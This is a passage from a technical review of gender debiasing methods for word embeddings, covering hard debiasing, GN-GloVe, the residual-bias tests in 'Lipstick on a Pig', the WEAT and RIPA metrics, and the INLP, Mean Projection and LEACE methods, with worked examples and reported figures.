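The paper's best-known result is that stereotyped analogies became rarer after debiasing. Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated their crowd study with the debiased vectors. Of the 150 best pairs, the number that a majority of workers considered stereotyped fell from 29 (19%) to 9 (6%), or from 38 to 13 with evenly split votes included. The number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician".

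Most of this improvement follows from how their generator scores pairs. It measures how nearly parallel the difference between the two words is to "she" minus "he". After equalization, "she" minus "he" lies entirely along g, while the difference between two neutral words has no component along g. Any pair of neutral words therefore scores zero, and "nurse–surgeon" could not have appeared on the new list however strongly the two words still differed in other stereotyped ways. Every pair on the new list contains at least one gender-specific word. The nine that the workers still considered stereotyped include "hostess–bartender", "ballerina–dancer" and "maid–housekeeper", and "elephant–lion" appears because "lion" is on the list of 218. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this evaluation "unorthodox", since it tests which new analogies the vectors produce, not which of the old ones survived.

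The tests of general quality are more informative. Two of them, RG and WS, compare the similarity of word vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words are, and the third consists of analogy questions. The scores for the reduced vocabulary were as follows.

| Test | Before | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG (similarity) | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| WS (similarity) | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
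| MSR (analogies) | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

The differences were just as small on the full vocabulary. In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) later applied hard debiasing to GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and tested them on six sets of similarity ratings and two sets of analogies. No score fell by more than 0.8 points. So with either algorithm, the method does little harm to these general abilities.

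It would be surprising if it did more. Take two neutral words with a cosine of 0.50, each leaning 0.08 towards the same gender, the average size for occupations. Neutralizing changes their cosine to

(0.50 − 0.08 × 0.08) / (1 − 0.08²) = 0.497

A change this small hardly affects a ranking of word pairs by similarity. But the projection also barely changes the similarity of pairs that are close because of a stereotype, unless both words have a large gender component.

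Bolukbasi and colleagues noted that bias can also exist between neutral words, and called it indirect bias. Their only evidence of how debiasing affects it is one example, a ranking of all occupations along the line from "football" to "softball". In the original vectors, the five closest to the softball end were "pitcher", "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". After hard debiasing, they were "pitcher", "infielder", "major leaguer", "bookkeeper" and "investigator". The stereotyped occupations had moved down and baseball terms up, but "bookkeeper", which has nothing to do with softball, was still fourth.

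They also give a formula for the share of a similarity that is due to gender. It compares the cosine of two words before and after removing g:

β = (cosine before − cosine after) / cosine before

β is 67% for "receptionist" and "softball", and 35% for "waitress" and "softball". But β can be high even when two words are hardly similar. Two words that each lean 0.3 towards "she" and have a cosine of 0.13, the average for random pairs in these vectors, would have a β of 66%. More importantly, β can't be used to check the result of debiasing. Debiasing removes the component along g from neutral words, so β becomes zero for every pair of them, including pairs that are still close because of a stereotype. Gonen and Goldberg point out that the 2016 paper never quantified indirect bias before and after debiasing, and their own tests of what remains led them to a much less favourable view of the method.

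### Confining gender to one coordinate

Hard debiasing repairs a finished embedding. Zhao and colleagues see two drawbacks in this. Any mistake in the list of neutral words carries over into the result, and the method completely removes gender information that may be essential in fields such as medicine and social science. Their alternative, GN-GloVe (gender-neutral GloVe), trains new vectors from the start and collects gender in one reserved coordinate, which a user can later keep or drop. Each vector consists of this coordinate, w(g), and all the others, w(a). Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

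J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is the ordinary GloVe objective. J_D pushes words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition apart in the reserved coordinate. In the main version, it is minus the absolute difference between the sum of w(g) over the male words and the sum over the female words, so the total gets smaller as the two groups separate. Training keeps every coordinate between −1 and 1 so that the groups can't separate without limit. J_E penalizes neutral words for having a component along v, the average difference between paired male and female words in the other coordinates. It is the sum of (v · w(a))² over all neutral words. The program recomputes v at the start of each pass through the data.

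These terms allow a neutral word to have a gendered value in the reserved coordinate, and "doctor" and "housekeeper" do lean in opposite directions there. The full vector still contains the stereotype, since the aim is only to put it where a user can delete it.

J_E is also a penalty and not an exact subtraction, so it leaves more of the lean in place. Zhao and colleagues measured the average size of the projections of occupations onto he–she. It was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe vectors, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. (The last figure is presumably not zero because they measured along he–she and not along the direction that had been removed, or because a few occupations were on the gender-specific list.)

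Hard debiasing is more thorough by this measure, but the argument for GN-GloVe is that it can distinguish gender differences that are part of a word's definition from those that are stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 440 questions, each with four word pairs to compare with "he–she". One pair differs in gender by definition ("waiter–waitress"), one reflects a stereotype ("doctor–nurse"), and two have no connection with gender. The definitional pair was the best match in 97.7% of questions with GN-GloVe, 84.1% with hard-debiased GloVe and 80.2% with ordinary GloVe.

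But GN-GloVe had been trained on the definitional pairs in 400 of the questions, so it had already seen most of the answers. In the remaining 40 questions, it chose the right pair 30 times, ordinary GloVe 23 times and hard-debiased GloVe 10 times. GN-GloVe still did best, but those 40 questions involve only two definitional pairs, which is very little to generalize from. Hard-debiased GloVe did much worse than ordinary GloVe, which suggests that hard debiasing can damage gender distinctions it is supposed to preserve.

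GN-GloVe did better than ordinary GloVe on most of the similarity tests and about two points worse on analogies. Zhao and colleagues say that their method doesn't need a separate classifier to find neutral words. It still has to sort the vocabulary into male, female and neutral words, which it does using their WordNet definitions. That removes one source of error, but which words may keep their gender still depends on how they are defined.

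### Two genders, treated as mirror images

All of these methods assume that gender is a line with two ends. The general formulas in the 2016 paper allow sets of more than two words, but with a single gender direction they can give those words only two distinct vectors. If "she", "he" and "they" were equalized together, all three would receive the same s and then move the same distance along g, in one direction or the other, so "they" would get exactly the same vector as "she" or "he". (If "they" lay exactly at the average, the formula would divide zero by zero.) Representing a third gender would require a subspace with more dimensions and word sets to define it. Zhao and colleagues leave non-binary gender to future work.

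Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, objects less to using two gender categories than to assuming they are symmetrical. "Spinster" is an insult and "bachelor" is not, so treating such words as equivalent apart from gender hides how the language demeans one group. Calado also argues that a stereotyped association need not be harmful in itself. Associating femininity with "delicate" may suggest subtlety or weakness, and it does harm when people use it as a basis for treating women as in need of control. A projection onto g measures harmful and harmless associations in the same way.

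The point about symmetry applies to equalizing only if someone has put such a pair on the list, and whether equalizing that pair is a fault depends on the task. A program that detects insults needs to treat "spinster" as one, whereas a program that ranks job applicants arguably should ignore the difference. The point about harm is harder to answer within the method, because the size of a projection doesn't show how a program will use it.

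### Change the vectors or change society?

Bolukbasi and colleagues raise the objection that embeddings merely reflect society, so people should try to change society rather than the embeddings. They reply that computer systems increasingly rely on embeddings, and that debiased embeddings could help in a small way to reduce bias in society. They add that machine learning should at least not amplify that bias.

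Ethayarajh and colleagues compared how strongly words were associated with gender in the text of Wikipedia and in word2vec vectors trained on it. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words there was no real difference, with an average strength of 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors. For 68 stereotyped words the average rose from 0.253 to 0.450, and for "nurse" the association with women rose from 0.190 to 1.047. They attribute the increase to the vectors also picking up associations through shared neighbouring words. Putting text counts on the same scale as vectors requires two constants that they had to estimate or assume, so the contrast between the two groups of words is more reliable than the exact figures.

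This supports the authors' reply, since the vectors amplify the stereotypes in the text. But it doesn't fully justify the method. Avoiding amplification would mean reducing the gender association of "nurse" to its level in the text, whereas hard debiasing reduces it to zero. Reducing it to zero is justified only if programs should not use the association even where it is accurate. Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that such associations may be useful statistical information in special cases, but recommend erring on the side of neutrality because of the risk of discrimination.

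Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, who developed WEAT, preferred a different remedy. In a blog post on the 2016 paper, Bryson (2016) asked who should choose the new norms if programs begin to use language as no human culture does, and whether people want technology companies to choose them. Bryson would rather use measurements of bias to help people change their culture deliberately, and described the alternative as "injected subliminal cultural change". Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue in their draft that people can recognize prejudice only by its harmful consequences, so no algorithm can eliminate it on its own and a system has to compensate for it.

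*Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) summarizes their criticism that debiasing changes a system's model of the world when it should change how the system acts on that model. Narayanan, quoted in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, recommended treating biases as part of the language and deciding explicitly which of them are acceptable. Developers would then make the correction in each application, where people know what a decision is for and whom it affects. But this approach depends on every developer who downloads a set of vectors making the correction, whereas debiased vectors also reach developers who have never thought about the problem.

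## What is left after the gender direction is removed, and why?

Hard debiasing makes "nurse" equally close to "she" and "he", but can leave it much closer to "receptionist" than to "captain". Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that this kind of residual bias is widespread. A classifier could still predict which gender a strongly gendered word had originally leaned towards from its debiased vector, with about 89% accuracy after hard debiasing and 97% with GN-GloVe. It is less clear how much of this is stereotype, because words about sport or clothing also belong together for reasons that have little to do with gender.

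### Why the groups survive

Two more words show the mechanism in the invented three-coordinate example, where the first coordinate is the gender direction. "Receptionist" is (0.48, 0.36, 0.80) and "captain" is (−0.48, −0.36, 0.80), so they lean equally far in opposite directions along the gender coordinate.

| | Before | After neutralizing |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.36, 0.48, 0.80) | (0, 0.514, 0.857) |
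| receptionist | (0.48, 0.36, 0.80) | (0, 0.410, 0.912) |
| captain | (−0.48, −0.36, 0.80) | (0, −0.410, 0.912) |
| nurse · receptionist | 0.986 | 0.993 |
| nurse · captain | 0.294 | 0.571 |
| receptionist · captain | 0.280 | 0.663 |

After neutralizing, none of the three words has a component along the gender direction, so DirectBias is exactly zero. "Receptionist" has a dot product of 0.638 with both the equalized "she" and the equalized "he". But the second coordinate is still positive for "nurse" and "receptionist" and negative for "captain". Anyone who knew that "nurse" leaned female and "captain" leaned male before neutralizing could guess from this coordinate that "receptionist" had leaned female too.

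The projection brought "captain" closer to the other two words. In a real embedding the change is usually far smaller, because most vectors have only a small component along the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg likewise note that, almost by definition, most pairs of words stay as similar as they were.

Projecting out the gender direction usually leaves traces of gender, because the rest of a word's vector is also related to whether the word leans male or female. George, Chew and Needell (2023) explain this relation in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*. Suppose writers use "handsome" mostly for men and "sentimental" mostly for women, and most of the engineers they write about are men. "Handsome" will then occur near "engineer" more often than "sentimental" will, even if nobody believes that engineers are especially handsome. This also happens in sentences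 without a pronoun or a name, since an engineer in such a sentence is still more likely to be a man.

They also built a text in which gender was the only link between certain words. They invented twenty adjectives and twenty nouns, and assigned half of each to be female and half male. They then added 32,000 sentences of the form "she is an [adjective] [noun]" or "he is an [adjective] [noun]" to 3 million sentences from the web. Each pairing of a female adjective with a female noun occurred 90 times with "she" and 10 times with "he", and these counts were reversed for male pairings. Each mixed pairing occurred 30 times with each pronoun.

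With these numbers, once a reader knows the pronoun, the adjective gives no further information about the noun. Among the sentences with "she", three quarters have a female adjective, three quarters have a female noun, and nine sixteenths have both, as independent choices would give. Yet over both pronouns together, each matching pair occurs 100 times and each mixed pair only 60. In GloVe vectors trained on this text, the association between the adjectives and the nouns had a median WEAT effect size of 1.998, out of a maximum of 2.

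Replacing the pronouns at random would make every invented word appear equally often with "she" and "he", but the counts of 100 and 60 would stay the same. Removing the gender direction has much the same limitation, because it removes each word's association with the pronouns but leaves the associations between words that the pronouns helped to create.

### The tests in *Lipstick on a Pig*

Gonen and Goldberg compared the hard-debiased Google News vectors with the originals. They also compared GN-GloVe, which is trained to confine gender to one coordinate, with ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same corpus. They excluded the words that each method treats as gendered by definition, leaving 26,189 words for the first comparison and 47,698 for the second. They measured each word's original bias by its projection onto the he–she direction in the untreated vectors.

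The clustering test used the k-means algorithm to divide the 500 most female and the 500 most male words into two groups. K-means assigns each word to the group whose centre is nearest to its vector, without using the gender labels. If nothing related to gender were left in the vectors, the groups should match the labels little better than chance, or about 50%.

Another test uses a word's neighbours. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to female words like "she" than to male ones, but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which all originally leaned female. Gonen and Goldberg therefore proposed measuring a word's bias by the share of male-leaning or female-leaning words among its nearest neighbours (100 of them, according to Zhang and colleagues). They calculated how closely this share correlated with the original bias, both for the general vocabulary and for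 the occupations listed in the 2016 paper.

Finally, they took the 5,000 most biased words, half from each gender, and trained a classifier on a random 1,000 of them. They used a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries between groups, and tested whether it could predict the original gender of the other 4,000 words from their vectors alone.

| Test | Original word2vec | Hard-debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
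|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation with neighbours, vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

After debiasing, all the figures are still much closer to their original values than to chance, but hard debiasing did have some effect. The classifier's errors rose from 70 to about 445 out of 4,000. Among occupations, the share of the variation in original bias that the neighbours account for (the squared correlation) fell from 56% to 37%.

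GN-GloVe does better than hard debiasing in the clustering test and worse in the classifier test, probably because k-means finds only the largest differences among the words, whereas a classifier trained on labelled examples can also use smaller ones. Gender may no longer be the largest difference among the words in GN-GloVe, but a classifier can still detect it easily. The comparison is rough because the two methods were tested on different vocabularies and training texts.

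The clustering and classifier tests also use only the most biased words. For hard debiasing, 5,000 words are about a fifth of the vocabulary and 1,000 words about 4%. The results therefore provide little evidence about weakly biased words, which are the majority.

#### Names, careers and family

Gonen and Goldberg also repeated Caliskan and colleagues' three WEAT tests for gender. Two of them had used words such as "girl" and "brother", which the debiasing methods already handle well, so Gonen and Goldberg used first names in all three. For hard debiasing, the p-values were 0 for career and family words, 0.00016 for mathematics and arts, and 0.0467 for science and arts. For GN-GloVe they were 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064. A p-value of 0.000077 corresponds to one of the 12,870 possible splits.

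These results show that associations with names remain, but Gonen and Goldberg give no effect sizes, so we can't tell how strong the associations are. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) reports effect sizes. They trained their own word2vec vectors on Wikipedia and applied hard debiasing. The effect size for the association of names with career and family words fell only from 1.88 to 1.81.

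#### Other languages and embeddings

Other papers have found much the same. In *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings*, hard debiasing left the match between clusters and gender at 100% in one embedding and 99.9% in another. In a third, the match fell from 61.1% to 60.5%, but this is hardly evidence either way because the words barely clustered by gender before debiasing. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) reports that the original labels could be recovered almost perfectly from GN-GloVe and from GloVe vectors after hard debiasing.

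### A proof that the projection works

These results do not necessarily contradict the proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that projecting out the gender differences can be equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus, since the proof uses a narrower definition of bias.

Write M(w, x) for the entry that links a word w to a neighbouring word x in the table of associations that word2vec and GloVe compress. In the proof, w counts as unbiased with respect to "she" and "he" if M(w, she) = M(w, he). If the compression loses nothing, each entry is the dot product of w's vector and the vector that x has as a neighbour, written x′ here. Therefore

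M(w, she) − M(w, he) = w · (she′ − he′) = λ w · (she − he)

The last step assumes that each word's two vectors are proportional, with constant λ. Subtracting from w its projection onto "she" minus "he" makes the right-hand side zero, so the two entries become equal. Hard debiasing does not meet all the proof's conditions, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it.

Even where the result applies, it covers only the entries for the defining words. The entry linking "nurse" to "receptionist" becomes λ times the dot product of their vectors with the gender direction removed, which is usually close to its earlier value. So an "unbiased corpus" in this sense can still contain the patterns that Gonen and Goldberg measured. George and colleagues' invented sentences, with the pronouns replaced at random, would be part of such a corpus.

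Ethayarajh and colleagues write that debiasing with a limited set of pairs does not erase "all vestiges of gender" from a word, because the proof does not cover pairs outside the set, such as "policewoman" and "policeman". They say this may explain why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster the words. That is probably part of the explanation, but the words can still cluster even when the set includes every gendered pair. In the three-coordinate example, you could add any number of gendered pairs that differ only along the first coordinate, and the second coordinate would still separate "captain" from "nurse".

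### WEAT and a proposed replacement

Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that WEAT overstates bias, partly because of word frequency. WEAT uses cosines, which divide the dot product by the lengths of the vectors, and frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Suppose a word of length 1 has a dot product of 2 with both "x" and "y", whose lengths are 4 and 5. The word is unbiased by the definition in the proof, but its cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, so it would count as closer to "x" under WEAT. They concede that this seldom causes trouble in tests of gender, because words like "boy" and "girl" are about equally frequent.

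Their other reason is that the effect size can be large when the underlying difference is tiny. If each target set contains a single word, the effect size is the difference between the two words' associations divided by a standard deviation half that size, so it is always 2 or −2. A researcher can get either answer by choosing the attribute words. "Door" is more male than "curtain" when they are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman", both times with the maximum effect size and a p-value of 0. Sets of eight words do not reach the maximum automatically, but the effect size still measures how consistently the two sets differ, not how large the difference in cosine is.

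Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, agree that WEAT is flawed but argue that it can underestimate bias as well as overestimate it. For example, WEAT subtracts one set's average association from the other's, so if two sets of occupations both lean towards "he" by the same amount, the difference is zero. They also argue that the scores of different embeddings are not comparable. These flaws mainly affect the tests with names, since clustering, neighbour counts and the classifier do not use WEAT.

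As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a word w and a single pair such as "she" and "he", it is

RIPA = w · (she − he) / |she − he|

With several pairs, the first principal component of their differences replaces the fraction. This is the projection from the 2016 paper, except that w keeps its original length. The advantage is that the number can be related to the text. For word2vec, under the conditions of the proof, it is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between w's probability near "she" and its probability near "he". This made it possible to compare the gender association of "nurse" in Wikipedia with its association in the vectors. For GloVe the interpretation is less direct, because the formula also contains learned constants.

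RIPA deliberately has no significance test, because the likelihood that an association is accidental depends on how often the words occur together in the corpus, and the vectors alone do not contain that information. "Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations", which introduced RIPA, argues that WEAT's p-values give a false impression of certainty for the same reason.

They also claim that replacing "man" and "woman" with another pair, such as "king" and "queen", would have a negligible effect on RIPA. Zhang and colleagues tested this claim on 320 occupations, and 91 of them (28%) switched between leaning male and leaning female. "Surgeon" leans male on RIPA with "she" and "he", but female with "woman" and "man". RIPA agreed closely with the ordinary projection when both used the same pair, so the choice of pair matters more than the choice between the two formulas.

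Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour measure was even less stable. Fewer than 15% of the occupations kept the same direction of bias with all ten defining pairs, compared with about a quarter for the other two measures. Like a projection, the measure is poor evidence about any single word. For example, it classified "bull" as female when the defining pair was "woman" and "man".

More fundamentally, RIPA cannot detect residual bias among neutralized words. Like DirectBias, it is zero for all of them, including those that are still close together because of a stereotype.

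### Removing more than one direction

An obvious response is to remove more of the gender-related space. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove*, tested this with GloVe, word2vec and FastText, an algorithm related to word2vec that also uses the pieces of each word. They computed the principal components of the differences between gendered words and ranked them by how much of the variation each accounts for. The first accounted for about 48%, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for more than 93%. They then removed the first component, the first two, and so on, measuring the result each time.

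Removing the first component reduced direct bias almost to zero, and removing more made little difference. WEAT scores fell more slowly and unevenly, sometimes rising from one step to the next, and the pattern differed across the three embeddings. Removing any single component and keeping the rest had little effect on WEAT scores.

The fall in direct bias only confirms that the subtraction worked. The WEAT result is more informative because the procedure does not determine it in advance. It suggests that no small set of directions contains all the associations that WEAT measures. But Kresin and colleagues report WEAT as normalized curves rather than effect sizes, so their results show the shape of the decline but not how much association remains at the end.

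They measured the damage to the embedding in two ways. One is the average distance that the vectors move. If u₁ to uₖ are the removed components, a vector v moves by

√((v · u₁)² + … + (v · uₖ)²)

The first measure can only grow as k grows, so its steady rise is expected. The second, the share of a word's nearest neighbours that stay the same, could have held steady but declined overall. A vector gets its meaning from its similarity to other words, so this decline is a real loss.

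Hall Maudslay and colleagues had already tried a version of hard debiasing that removes two directions. The effect size for the association of names with career and family words fell from 1.88 to 1.67 on Wikipedia, and from 1.74 to 1.15 on Gigaword, a large collection of news agency text. When they also added thousands of first names to the pairs the method equalizes, the effect size fell to 0.85 on Wikipedia and to 0.59 on Gigaword, where it was no longer statistically significant.

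But the groups of stereotyped words hardly changed. Hall Maudslay and colleagues clustered the 1,000 most biased words and scored the clusters for purity, which is 1 when they match the gender labels exactly. Even with the added names, purity fell by only 1% on Wikipedia and 11% on Gigaword. A researcher who tested these vectors with WEAT alone might therefore conclude that most of the bias was gone.

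The method also damaged gender distinctions that should stay. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested 506 analogies about family relations, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". On Gigaword, the error rate rose from 9.3% with the untreated vectors to 27.1% with the best version of hard debiasing, and on Wikipedia it rose from 8.7% to 18.8%. Projection can therefore remove definitional gender while leaving most of the stereotyped groups in place.

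### Topic or gender?

The most serious objection to Gonen and Goldberg's conclusion is that some of the surviving clusters may consist of words about the same subject. Schröder and colleagues suggest that the clusters could reflect relations independent of gender, such as types of occupation that happen to coincide with stereotypes. Partly for this reason, they do not accept the clusters as evidence against measuring bias with cosines.

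The words in the clustering test make this plausible. Gonen and Goldberg list the five highest and five lowest words of each group of 500. The female words include "petite", "bra", "breastfeeding", "diets" and "sew", and the male words include "rookie", "training camp", "journeyman", "teammates" and "knee surgery". At least half of the ten male words come from sports reporting, and a good embedding should place "rookie" near "training camp". The female list also contains "mums", which is gendered by definition and appears only because it was missing from the list of gender-specific words. Twenty words out of 1,000 are too few to estimate how common such cases are, but they show that a score of 50% is not a sensible target.

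Bolukbasi and colleagues foresaw the problem in 2016. They wrote that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for other reasons, and that the same is true of "footballer" and "football". They thought most associations combine gender with other factors that are "difficult to disentangle". Their stated aims included reducing gender associations among neutral words and preserving associations within stereotyped categories, such as words about fashion or football. A perfect score on the clustering test would conflict with the second aim. They also said they had no ground truth for how much of a similarity is due to gender, so they offered only an example of indirect bias after debiasing.

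#### Changing gender and keeping the topic

One way to separate the two is to change the gender in a text but not its subject. Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped the gendered words and first names in a randomly chosen half of the documents in a corpus, so that "he" became "she" and a man's name became a woman's name of similar frequency. An article about football is still about football after the swap, so if the clusters in vectors trained on the new text are weaker, the difference must come mainly from the gendered words and names.

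The clusters were weaker. Their purity fell by 58% on Gigaword, to 0.420, and by 39% on Wikipedia, to 0.609. So topic can't be the whole explanation. But these percentages sound more impressive than they are, because purity falls quickly with the first few errors. If a share p of the words is in the right group and the errors are spread evenly, the score is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A purity of 0.420 then means that about 86% of the words are in the right group, and 0.609 means about 92%. A classifier trained on the new Wikipedia vectors still recovered the original gender of 88.9% of the words.

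Some of what remains after the swap may reflect gender rather than topic, because swapping "he" and "she" cannot change how often "handsome" occurs near "engineer". The experiment therefore gives a lower limit for the part that gender plays. Hall Maudslay and colleagues still think that some of what remains should be kept. "Engineer" and "car" may both be associated with men, but they are also associated with each other for reasons that probably have little to do with gender.

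The other approach is to test words that share a stereotype but have little subject matter in common. George and colleagues note that nobody knows how dispersed stereotyped words ought to be. They used WEAT to compare adjectives with occupations. The female adjectives included "affectionate", "sentimental" and "fussy", and the male ones "handsome", "courageous" and "boastful". The occupations were the ten with the highest share of women and the ten with the highest share of men in United States labour statistics. In GloVe vectors trained on web text, the median effect size over ten training runs was 1.14. After they swapped gendered words in the corpus, the median was 1.03, well within the range of results from the original text.

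This is better evidence of stereotype than the clusters are, since "sentimental" and "librarian" do not belong to a common topic. It is still imperfect, because the lists also include the adjective "sympathetic" and the occupation "therapist", and sympathy is arguably part of a therapist's job. George and colleagues did not test hard-debiased vectors either. But hard debiasing changes the similarity between two neutral words only by removing their components along the gender direction, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better.

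#### Does the cause matter?

The topic objection weakens the evidence that debiased vectors are still full of stereotypes, since a classifier can score well by recognizing sports terms. It does not answer Gonen and Goldberg's main worry, that programs could discriminate without using gender as such. A program that ranks job applicants could favour men by favouring words about football, and this would disadvantage women even if "football" and "teammates" are similar for a good reason.

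However, a program does not always use a cue that is available to it. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* includes a debiasing method meant to reduce unwanted closeness between stereotyped words. A classifier could still recover the original labels from the method's vectors with high accuracy, yet the method did well on several other tests of gender bias, including one that measures which person in a sentence a system links to a pronoun. The paper concludes that many practical applications do not require removing this grouping of stereotyped words completely.

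## Do stronger methods remove what the projection leaves?

Later methods do better than hard debiasing on some of Gonen and Goldberg's tests, but none of them removes every trace of gender. After iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the best known of them, a linear classifier does no better than chance at predicting whether a word originally leaned male or female, but a small neural network is still right for 85% of the words. LEACE, a method from 2023, also prevents linear classifiers from recovering gender and changes the vectors much less, but its proof doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers.

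### INLP: find a direction, remove it, repeat

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used classifiers to find what to remove, whereas Gonen and Goldberg had used one to show that gender was still there. They took a set of GloVe vectors and labelled the 7,500 most male-leaning and 7,500 most female-leaning words, as measured by projection onto the he–she direction, and added 7,500 neutral words. Then they trained a linear classifier to tell the groups apart. Such a classifier scores a word by the dot product of its vector x with a unit vector w, so projecting out w gives every word a score of zero, and that classifier can no longer tell the groups apart.

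But a new classifier trained on the projected vectors may find another direction that partly separates the groups. INLP projects that direction out too, and repeats the process until new classifiers do no better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds.

In the invented three-coordinate example, neutralizing left "receptionist" at (0, 0.410, 0.912) and "captain" at (0, −0.410, 0.912). A further round could remove the second coordinate, leaving both words at (0, 0, 0.912). That would erase the trace of gender along with everything else that distinguished the two words. With 300 dimensions, one more round removes far less of the information that distinguishes words, but it always removes some.

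Before INLP, a linear classifier separated male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy. Afterwards, accuracy was 49.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Cluster purity also fell from 1 to 0.0031, which means that about 53% of the words were in the right group if the errors were evenly spread. For hard-debiased word2vec vectors, Gonen and Goldberg had found 92.5% of the words in the right group.

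Removing more directions is not the whole reason for this. After ten rounds of INLP the linear classifier was right for 54.4% of the words, but it still managed 80.7% when Ravfogel and colleagues instead removed the ten differences between pairs such as "she" and "he". (A classifier for three groups can use up to three directions per round, so ten rounds may have removed more than ten.)

How much gender information seems to remain depends on the classifier used to look for it. A support vector machine with curved boundaries, the type Gonen and Goldberg used in 2019, did no better than chance on the INLP vectors, but a neural network with one hidden layer reached 85.0% accuracy. Repeating only the 2019 test would therefore have missed the remaining information.

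The neighbours of occupations changed much less than the clusters. The correlation between an occupation's original lean and the lean of its neighbours fell from 0.852 to 0.734. Hard debiasing had lowered it slightly more in word2vec. One possible explanation is that projecting out w reduces the squared distance between two words x and y by exactly ((x − y) · w)². If "nurse" and "receptionist" lean equally far along w, they stay as far apart as before. INLP can bring male-leaning words closer to "nurse", but it can't move "receptionist" away. Ravfogel and colleagues add that "chemist" may still count as male by its neighbours because it lies near other science words, so part of the remaining correlation reflects topic.

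### What 35 rounds do to word meaning

INLP appeared to improve the embedding on similarity ratings, although one would expect removing so many directions to damage it. The correlation with human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489 on SimLex-999, a standard test, and scores on three other tests also improved. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that many words have a large gender component unrelated to how people judge similarity, but they did not test this.

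Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. Removing gender with a single projection barely changed the score (0.385). Projecting out 34 random directions as well raised it to 0.478 on average, and projecting out 35 random directions without the gender projection gave 0.447. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having fewer dimensions rather than from removing gender.

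INLP looks worse when judged by the neighbours of individual words. It replaced 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words. Some of the changes are harmless ("ordered" replaced "purchase" as a neighbour of "order"), but two of the three words nearest to "initial" were now misspellings of it. First names changed most, with 56 of 66 neighbours replaced. The nearest neighbour of "Robert" changed from "Richard" to "Pattinson", and that of "Sophia" became "Hagia".

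This also weakens INLP's WEAT result. After INLP, none of the three associations tested with first names was still significant (p = 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761). But if "Robert" now stands mainly for a film actor and "Sophia" for a building in Istanbul, first names are a poor test of how the embedding relates men and women to careers.

### One direction is enough against linear classifiers

Mean Projection, the single projection that Haghighatkhah and colleagues used, removes the difference between the average male-leaning and female-leaning vectors. It reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6% in one step, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach that level. It replaced only 8 of the 120 neighbours. On the harder tests it did about as well as INLP, with 81.6% accuracy for the neural network and a neighbour correlation of 0.745.

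INLP needs more rounds because a support vector machine chooses its direction from the words near the border between the groups and ignores most of the others. The number of rounds therefore reflects how the algorithm chooses directions, and it doesn't support the conclusion of Ravfogel and colleagues that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

In 2026, Klein and colleagues reported that the best single coordinate out of 768 in the Dutch BERT model they trained identified the gender of words with over 77% accuracy, and that a classifier without that coordinate still reached more than 92%. They take this as agreeing with Ravfogel and colleagues, but a similar caution applies here. A single direction can draw on all 768 coordinates, so one projection can be enough to hide gender from linear classifiers even when many coordinates carry information about it.

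### LEACE and its guarantee

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also makes the two averages equal. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this is exactly what protection against linear classifiers requires, and derived the smallest change that achieves it:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all vectors. The matrix W "whitens" the data, which means that it rescales and mixes the coordinates until all directions have the same variance and none are correlated. P projects onto the direction that separates the group averages in the whitened space, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. With two groups, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

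r(x) = x − a d, where a = (dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) / (dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d)

and d is the difference between the two averages. LEACE therefore subtracts a multiple of the same vector d as Mean Projection, but it takes the correlations between coordinates into account in choosing the multiple.

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, each with average 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The groups' averages differ only in the first coordinate. Mean Projection sets the first coordinate to 0. LEACE sets it to 0.8 times the second, which is the best linear estimate of the first coordinate from the second. Since the second coordinate has the same average in both groups, this estimate does too. The average squared change is 1 for Mean Projection and 0.36 for LEACE.

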